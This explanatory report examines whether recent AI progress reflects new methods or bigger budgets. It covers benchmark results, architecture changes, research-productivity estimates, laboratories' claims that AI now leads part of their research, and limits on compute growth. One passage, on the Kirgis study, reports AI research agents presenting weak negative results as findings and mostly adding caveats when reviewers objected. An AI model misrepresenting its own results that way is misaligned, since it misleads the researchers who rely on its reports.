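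Extra compute also raised the o3 preview's score by about 12 points, from 75.7% to 87.5%. OpenAI had trained the preview on part of the public puzzle set, and the version of o3 it released the following April scored only 53% at its medium setting. But no earlier model had come close to the preview's scores, even with large budgets, so the jump from 5% to 75.7% is better evidence for a new method than the gain from extra compute.

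ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. At first, the best frontier model scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working text.

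Only the 62.7% is comparable with other models' scores. Both tests used the same model, so the 37-point gap shows how much the surrounding software can matter. Managing a model's notes well might count as a new method, but it is not a new way of training a network. The scores also can't show how much of the rise since March came from better training methods, larger budgets or practice on similar games.

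### How far "a single architecture" still holds

Reasoning training changed how developers use the transformer but did not replace it. Researchers have also changed the network itself, mostly to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. That matters more now that models write long answers.

Some changes keep attention but reduce the memory or computation it needs. DeepSeek's V2 model of 2024 stores keys and values in compressed form, which cut the memory they take up by 93% compared with the company's previous large model. Its V3.2 model of 2025 uses a small network that needs little compute to choose about 2,000 earlier tokens for each position to attend to. DeepSeek reported benchmark results similar to the previous version's and cut its prices by more than half.

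Hybrid models replace most attention layers with layers that carry a running memory of fixed size, as an LSTM does. The newer layers, which include state-space layers and linear attention, update this memory more simply, so a chip can process many positions at once during training. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has three such layers for every layer of full attention. It needed up to 75% less memory for past text and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context, but its training was only about 1.16 times as efficient.

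Text diffusion models change the order of writing by starting from a passage of hidden or scrambled tokens and filling in many at once over several rounds. Mercury Coder, a 2025 model from the start-up Inception Labs, works this way but still uses a transformer. It produced more than 1,000 tokens a second on one H100 chip, up to ten times as fast as other models built for speed, though it did not score higher than the best models.

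Training methods have also changed. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, disputes Byrnes's low estimate of the gains. It lists many recent changes in open models and credits one of them, a new optimiser called Muon, with a roughly twofold gain. It also claims a gain of more than tenfold on a common-sense test without distillation or synthetic data. That figure comes from comparing whole families of models, so it may include the effect of better selection of ordinary data.

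Developers have changed the 2017 transformer, so the field does not use "a single architecture" in the strict sense. The phrase is still a fair description at a coarser level, because nearly every leading open model combines attention with feedforward layers and learns through backpropagation. Most of the measured gains from these changes are in speed and memory, which could still raise capability indirectly by making longer answers and more reinforcement learning practical.

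Closed laboratories publish much less about their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design, training compute or training method. Google has said that Gemini 2.5 is a mixture-of-experts transformer, but not how large it is. A closed laboratory could be using a very different network, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Nothing in the open models suggests that strong results require a different network.

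The laboratories that set out to replace the current approach have published little that would test their alternatives. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, had released no model or research paper by the end of 2025. One of the largest published tests of LeCun's ideas, V-JEPA 2, predates AMI Labs. Meta released it in June 2025, while he still worked there. The model learned from more than a million hours of video to predict an abstract description of what happens next in a scene, rather than every pixel. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan a robot arm's movements in unfamiliar rooms, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up new objects and move them. V-JEPA 2 does not learn by predicting the next word, but it is still a transformer.

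## Whether more research effort yields more ideas

Benchmark scores are an indirect measure of research progress, because more money and data also raise them. A more direct approach is to compare the effort put into AI research with the methods it produces that stay in use.

Research effort has grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that the leading AI companies increased their staff two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Conference submissions have also grown, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth as exponential.

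The number of lasting methods has not grown nearly that fast. The strongest candidates since 2017 are the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and reasoning training. A more generous list would include others, and some recent methods may prove lasting, but nobody has produced a list that doubles or triples in length every year.

The number of published papers is a poor measure of the number of new ideas. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

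### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have studied this problem in older industries. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, defined research productivity as follows:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / number of researchers

Their best-known example is the computer chip. For decades manufacturers doubled the density of chips about every two years, but by the end of that period this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine, but did not study AI software.

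The same thing could be happening in AI. Suppose research staff and training efficiency both triple every year. Efficiency grows at a constant rate, so a chart would show no slowdown. But each tripling takes three times as many researchers as the last, so research productivity falls by two-thirds a year. The field could sustain this growth only as long as it could keep tripling its staff.

Progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find, if effort grows fast enough. Sunehag (2026) adds in *From Grind to Grasp* that whether ideas are getting harder to find may depend on whether one counts human effort or machine computation. When AI agents take over experiments, each improvement can require less human effort but more computation.

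The return to research is a more useful quantity for forecasts. It is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in logarithms. At a return of 1, doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency. If AI systems did all the research, doubling their efficiency would be like doubling the research workforce. With a return above 1, that larger workforce would more than double efficiency again, and progress would speed up without more chips or people. With a return below 1, each round of improvement would be smaller than the one before.

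Estimates of the return on research effort vary mostly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year. The next table applies that assumption to several efficiency estimates from earlier sections.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Factor per year | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for learning algorithms alone | 1.26 | 0.2 |
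| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.83 | 0.9 |
| Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI | 10 | 2.1 |

These estimates cover different things, and only the last includes post-training. Ho's survey of the literature found published estimates of the returns to AI software research both above and below 1. He notes that many of them assume efficiency grows only threefold a year, which may be too slow. On the other hand, they don't account for the possibility that the largest gains need larger training runs, which automated researchers could not supply through research effort alone.

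Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if AI systems improve fast enough both in the share of research tasks they can do and in how little compute they need for each task. Efficiency gains alone would leave research limited by the tasks that only people can do, and if AI systems only learned more tasks, the company would have to divide the same chips among more of them. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker one in 80%.

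The 49% depends heavily on one uncertain input, the speed of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training runs, so the true chance is lower if either becomes a bottleneck.

Researchers have tried to measure human effort directly in one small part of the field, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants in this online contest try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In July 2026, METR interviewed two prolific contestants and had a language model estimate from the code how many hours of work went into each record. The estimates were too low for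 the six records that the contestants could check, so METR raised all of them by 58%.

METR estimates that each 1% cut in training time since January 2025 took about 16 hours of work, and that this did not rise as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. By this estimate, research productivity was constant, rather than falling as Bloom and colleagues found elsewhere. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimate leaves out the work behind the papers the contestants drew on.

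The contest's early history may be more informative about the whole field. At first, contestants mostly copied or adapted known techniques, and a 1% gain cost about $200 of labour. Later, when they had to invent more of their own, it cost about $2,500. METR grouped the records by novelty and found that invented changes took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% gain as copied ones. Efficiency can thus rise quickly while people work through existing ideas, but new ideas may take much more effort.

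### What survived equal tuning

Many published gains are smaller than they look. A neural network's settings, such as how much it adjusts after each error, can affect its performance as much as its design does. Researchers usually tune these settings carefully for a new method, then compare it with an older result from someone who tuned less. In 2020 the journalist Matthew Hutson collected several studies of this problem in a *Science* article headed *Core progress in AI has stalled in some fields*.

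In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) compared the LSTM, a recurrent network, with two newer recurrent designs that had supposedly overtaken it in language modelling. They used the same automatic search to find good settings for all three, and tested them on a standard collection of newspaper text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

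At about 24 million parameters, the newer designs had published perplexities of 65.4 and 64.0. Tuning improved them to 62.2 and 59.7, but despite their claimed advantage, the tuned LSTM did better than both, at 58.3.

In metric learning, developers train a network to place pictures of the same thing close together and pictures of different things far apart, which is useful for image search. Papers from the four years before 2020 often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods about a decade old. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that some newer papers had used stronger networks than the papers they compared their results with, and that many had used the test images to decide when to stop training. The team trained about a dozen methods with the same network and the same method of choosing settings, and kept the test images out of training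 decisions. Under these conditions, the improvements over time were "marginal at best".

Research on pruning, which removes connections from a trained network to make it smaller, was in a worse state. *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers and found that more than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method. The papers used so many different tests that the review could not determine how much the field had progressed in thirty years. Progress was poorly measured, which does not prove that pruning had stalled.

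These studies are strong evidence that counts of record-breaking papers exaggerate progress. They are weaker evidence about AI as a whole, since Hutson sought out fields with this problem. Also, by 2020 the transformer had overtaken the recurrent designs that Melis and colleagues compared, and it kept its advantage when Gundlach's team tuned the LSTM's learning rate separately.

Later retests of changes to the transformer had results much like those of the earlier ones. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt many proposed variants in one codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Inventors of newer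 optimisers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. With equal tuning, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for a model with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast for one with 1.2 billion.

Muon was among the fastest in that comparison, so the roughly twofold gain that one of Byrnes's critics credited to it is probably too high for larger models. The 2020 picture has therefore changed in that a few large advances have held up very well, but much of the reported improvement between them still disappears when someone tunes the older method properly.

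### Whether the field has narrowed

If so many researchers work on variants of one design, they may be neglecting other ideas. To test this, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, sorted AI preprints into topics by their text and measured how many topics the field covered, how evenly researchers spread their work across them and how different the topics were. They found that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but received more citations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and compute.

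This supports Llion Jones's complaint that too many people work on the same thing, but "narrowing" is a stronger word than "stagnated". The data stop before language models became big business. Companies have become more secretive since then, so a repeat of the study would miss much of their work. The results also depend on how the software divides papers into topics.

Even a clear fall in diversity would not prove that researchers were having fewer good ideas. They may have left other topics because deep learning worked better, and concentrating on it may help them improve it faster. But they would miss discoveries in the topics they left, and nobody can count those by studying published papers.

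### What the laboratories report

AI companies now claim that their own models do part of their research. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He gave this as a reason to slow down.

OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

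Anthropic published a more detailed measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

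According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories, 378 at the finest level. It then used Claude to investigate how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model to assign the levels of AI contribution.

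By August, Claude led 26% of the work. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Claude had led less than 1% in February, though The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

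The index is good evidence that Anthropic's staff work differently now, although the company measured itself and had its own model do the grading. It is weaker evidence that they work faster. A category counts as led once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so a modest improvement that moves many categories at once can produce a large jump in the index. Even if the led tasks had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the work overall would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. People might gain more than that from AI help with the other tasks, but the index doesn't measure the time they save.

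### Writing code faster

The best evidence of acceleration is in programming. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems, and that each engineer was contributing about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, recorded 7.38 billion changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

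More code does not mean proportionally more research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on programming. If programming becomes eight times as fast, those 40 days shrink to 5 and the project takes 65 days, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

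Most estimates of the overall gain come from asking people. Anthropic's researchers reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such answers are unreliable. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, the questions and their framing in an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report. It added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

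### Improving known methods

Optimisation means making an existing method run faster or use fewer resources without changing its purpose. AI systems should be good at it, because a computer can measure every attempt. In August 2026, METR checked whether the rate of public discoveries had changed, treating January 2026 as the likely turning point. AI agents collected the data, and METR staff checked it but warned that it probably still contained mistakes.

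The clearest change was in computer security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Disclosures for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The more severe categories generally grew less, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew much less. METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated too, but by less. The number of combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July, though paper counts are no better a measure of ideas in mathematics than in AI.

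METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven optimisation series. The series include the rating of a chess program, which has gained about 50 points a year since 2013, and the theoretical speed limit for multiplying large matrices. Only two, the NanoGPT speedrun and a similar contest in image recognition, concern the training of neural networks. AI systems contributed to both, but the pace of improvement did not obviously change. An acceleration would be hard to detect in some of the other series, since one has annual releases and no figure yet for 2026, and another has had no new record since October 2023.

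Companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret. Their published examples are useful but small. Google reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a calculation in the Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. If efficiency improves 2.83-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 1% gain equals less than four days of progress at that rate.

The NanoGPT contest allows a direct comparison between agents and people. In its July study, METR had six models try to improve record 78, a program that trained the network in about 86 seconds. Each run was limited to five days, $10,000 and 32 H100 chips. METR compared the results with its estimate that each 1% gain takes $2,500 of human labour. A model's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve equal gains. The model would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less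 on a larger one.

| Model | Confirmed gain | Expenditure horizon at $1,000 of labour per 1% | At $2,500 | At $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the newer models' ideas were good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful in other models.

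The table's last three columns show that the dollar figures are fragile. The comparison also disadvantages the agents, because 70% to 90% of their cost was chip time for experiments, while the human figure counts only labour. Cheaper experiments would narrow the cost gap but probably would not have made the agents find much more, since their gains shrank as spending rose. METR also tested the agents alone, and a person working with one might do better than either alone.

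This is evidence that AI systems can now do some real optimisation cheaply. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, could not do so on this problem, but the other four models could, so the ability seems to be improving fast. But gains of 1% to 1.5% are too small to have accelerated the contest, in which human contestants had more than halved the training time since the start of 2025.

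### Finding new directions

Choosing a question and noticing that an approach has failed are harder to test because no program can score them, so Kirgis and colleagues used human graders. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

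Both agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that.

The agents spent less than half of their model budget, so more resources would not obviously have helped. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

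Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, but the grades were so low, and the reasons for them so specific, that bias is unlikely to explain them. Kirgis and colleagues released what material they could so that others could judge it.

On the other side, Sakana AI's automated system wrote a paper that scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop in 2025, and another company, Intology, reported an acceptance at a main conference. But companies can submit many papers and announce only the successes, so one acceptance is little evidence of reliability.

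Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which human experts rated AI research ideas highly compared with ideas from people. They also report an Anthropic test of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. These results suggest that AI judgement is improving on single, well-framed choices, but no public evidence establishes that AI has increased the number of new research directions.

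### Whether the gains feed back

AI assistance could still produce a lasting acceleration without brilliant ideas, if each better model sped up work on the next one by enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much would be enough, holding chips and human staff fixed:

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from efficiency) > 1

They set the return at 1, meaning that a small percentage increase in research effort raises efficiency by about the same percentage. From Epoch's data, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms, adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 15% efficiency gain adds roughly one point. The middle term is the increase in research effort from a model one point better than the last. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each one-point gain to lead to a gain of more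 than one point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If Anthropic's researchers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose about 9% per point, or about 4% if it only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback was getting stronger.

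Their conclusion could change with the assumed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which a fourfold productivity gain would pass but a twofold gain would not. METR's guess that AI use accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic also suggests a stronger effect than the public tests do. The guess and the test results could be compatible if newer models are much better, or if agents help a skilled researcher far more than they achieve alone. The calculation and METR's studies are not fully independent, because Tom Cunningham, first author of the NanoGPT study, works at METR.

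A feedback loop can also start and then stall. Suppose training costs $100 million, half for calculations that AI can speed up and half for work that it can't improve. If AI cuts the first half to $5 million, the total falls to $55 million. Cutting that $5 million to almost nothing saves at most another $5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them where results are easy to check. From outside, the early part of a spurt would look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

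## Whether forecasts depend on new ideas or on budgets

In the 2022 post, the student expected slower progress because most recent gains had come from larger budgets. Even if the scaling-only view is right about those gains, that conclusion follows only if budgets are about to stop growing or no new idea will make better use of them. Someone who expects budgets to keep growing and such ideas to arrive can agree with the student about the past and still forecast rapid progress.

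### Why scaling might be enough

Sutton (2019) made the best-known argument for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers have a roughly fixed amount of computing power during a typical project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period a general method that can use the extra power outperforms the specialised one.

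One of Sutton's examples is chess. The system that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and the result dismayed them.

If Sutton is right, it is not a bad sign that companies keep applying one general method with more compute. The transformer's record supports him, although AlphaFold 2 fits his argument less well, since its designers gained a lot by building geometry into the network. But his argument depends on computation getting cheaper, and most of the recent growth in compute came from spending more. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, while investment grows 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware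 accounts for only 31% of the growth in compute. Even if Sutton is right about which methods work best, progress could still slow down when spending does.

Two people who commented on the 2022 post thought its evidence supported the opposite conclusion. One argued that if a few ideas had achieved so much, a single new one might allow several more years of gains. The student replied that decades of advances had increased the use of computation at an unsustainable pace, and that the same leap would not happen again.

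Reasoning models have since partly supported the commenter's view. Developers had been using very little compute for reinforcement learning, so when they found one new use for it, they had room to scale it up for about two years. The next idea may not start from such a low base. But companies now own enormous data centres, so they could test a promising idea at large scale almost immediately.

The other commenter agreed that innovation might have slowed, but thought this was because researchers had stopped looking for alternatives to transformers, which seemed able to model almost anything. If that was true, the commenter thought, very capable AI was closer than people expected. Because so many researchers work on transformers, companies could also move many of them to neglected methods if transformers stopped improving, though nobody knows how good those methods are.

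### When budgets would reach their limits

Budgets can't keep growing several-fold a year for more than a few years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. After three more years of that growth, it would be spending about $2.6 trillion a year. After four, it would be spending $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the United States economy now produces.

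Money is already getting tighter for the companies that build the data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding. They can do this for some time, but lenders and shareholders will want evidence that the investment pays.

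Waiting for that evidence could slow growth well before the money runs out. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that investors will increase spending in steps and check the returns before each new one. Larger steps also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. At the growth rate of 2025, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035.

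Edelman and Ho acknowledge that companies sometimes build much faster. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. They also thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies could use a larger share of their chips for training. So far, the slowdown has not appeared in spending. Edelman and Ho put the growth in OpenAI's spending at about 2.2-fold a year, whereas Epoch's figure in November 2026 was threefold. But the longest waits apply to projects that companies are only now starting.

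Chip supply limits the whole industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant evidence of a further slowdown. The leading AI companies can grow faster than this for a while by taking chips from other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started with a quarter of the total, and their use grew fourfold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years. Epoch AI concludes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that scaling beyond that point "would require an economic transformation".

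An older estimate gives a slightly later date for single training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calculated that by 2030 there could be enough chips for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The largest known run as of July 2026 trained xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. If training compute grew fivefold a year from that release, the largest run would reach the bottom of the range in late 2028 and the central estimate in early 2030.

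Data might run short at around the same time. Llama 2 70B was trained on two trillion tokens. A run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about a million times as much compute, so under the Chinchilla rule it would need about a thousand times as much text, or 2,000 trillion tokens. The indexed web has about 500 trillion words. Epoch thought images, video and audio could plausibly triple the supply of data, and developers can also repeat text or generate more.

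Developers have also increased compute by training for longer, but run lengths will probably stop growing sooner. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects companies to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster.

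It is harder to say when electricity will become the limit. The largest known data centre in mid-2026 drew about 1.1 gigawatts, the output of a large power station. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so electricity has not yet stopped companies from building larger sites.

These estimates suggest that growth in compute will slow noticeably between about 2027 and 2030. Most come from one research group, so they are not independent, and several assume that today's trends continue until they reach a limit.

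### An earlier warning

In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre, warned that the growth in compute could not last and that a slowdown might already have begun. It gave three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion as data moved between thousands of processors.

CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 network that popularised deep learning. This works out at about 5.3-fold growth a year. Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, with a 90% range of four to six. Growth has therefore hardly slowed from the rate implied by CSET's figure.

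All three problems were real, but companies paid to overcome them. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022, and that developers trained the leading models of 2024 on about 100,000 faster ones. CSET also expected researchers to turn from brute force to methods for specific applications, and suggested AlphaFold as an early example. Instead, developers spent the most on general-purpose models. CSET did better in predicting that efficient algorithms would become more important.

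Carey's 2018 calculation and the student's forecast also put the end of budget growth too early, which is some reason to distrust the next such warning. But a hundredfold increase from $10 million is $1 billion, which several companies can afford, while the same increase from $40 billion is $4 trillion. The failure of the earlier warnings is therefore weak evidence that growth can continue for another decade.

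### What slower growth would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay longer time horizons. In their model, Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute spent on experiments, and A is the multiplier from better methods:

Y = F(A × C)

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

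Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If experiments grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and companies divide compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, then:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much compute would multiply the horizon by 2.8 if methods stayed the same, and by 7.7 once the extra experiments made possible by that compute had improved the methods.

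To test part of the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since models within each family share the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and the team inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores.

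The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Compared with the simple trend, this slowdown would delay a 50% success rate on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and an 80% success rate by seven years. The delay is longer for 80% because models would still be further from that level when the slowdown began. If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling-off may indicate, the delays would be longer, and the delay in reaching 50% on week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

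The model fits recent history poorly in one respect. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but by Globaia's figures it has doubled every 129 days since 2023. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have risen by about two-thirds, but frontier training compute shows no such rise. The horizon had also reached about 17 hours in 2026, a tenth of a working month. If that measurement is roughly right, AI models may cover much of the remaining distance before compute growth slows, which would shorten the delay.

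Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods, so automated researchers could not speed up progress on a fixed supply of chips. People who hold the acceleration view will object more strongly to this assumption. When the team added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%. But that calculation used the growth of OpenAI's staff, and millions of automated researchers would be a very different input.

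By contrast, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, assumes that methods will keep improving regardless of compute. It argues that even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, methods would improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years.

These assumptions lead to very different forecasts. If investment stopped growing while hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year and methods threefold, growth in effective compute would fall to 62% of its previous rate, and a seven-month doubling time for the horizon would become about 11 months. If methods instead slowed along with compute, as in Whitfill's model, growth would fall to 31% of its previous rate and the doubling time would become about 23 months. Progress would continue in both cases, but the evidence on scale-dependent improvements favours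 the longer doubling time, because methods that save more at larger budgets stop gaining when budgets stop growing.

### Two reasons to expect a slowdown soon

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that developers could scale up reinforcement learning so much only because they started from a very low base, and that further increases of that size will soon be impractical. He guesses that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would now need about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Better results would then have to come mainly from longer answers, which cost more each time someone uses the model.

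In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord predicted a bit of slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought companies could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. The slowing he predicted for 2026 has not shown up on Epoch AI's index, where the top score rose at least as fast that year as before. But Ord warned that benchmarks now overstate general progress, and Epoch's *Our latest work* gives that warning some support. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own staff, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met its standard for an employee.

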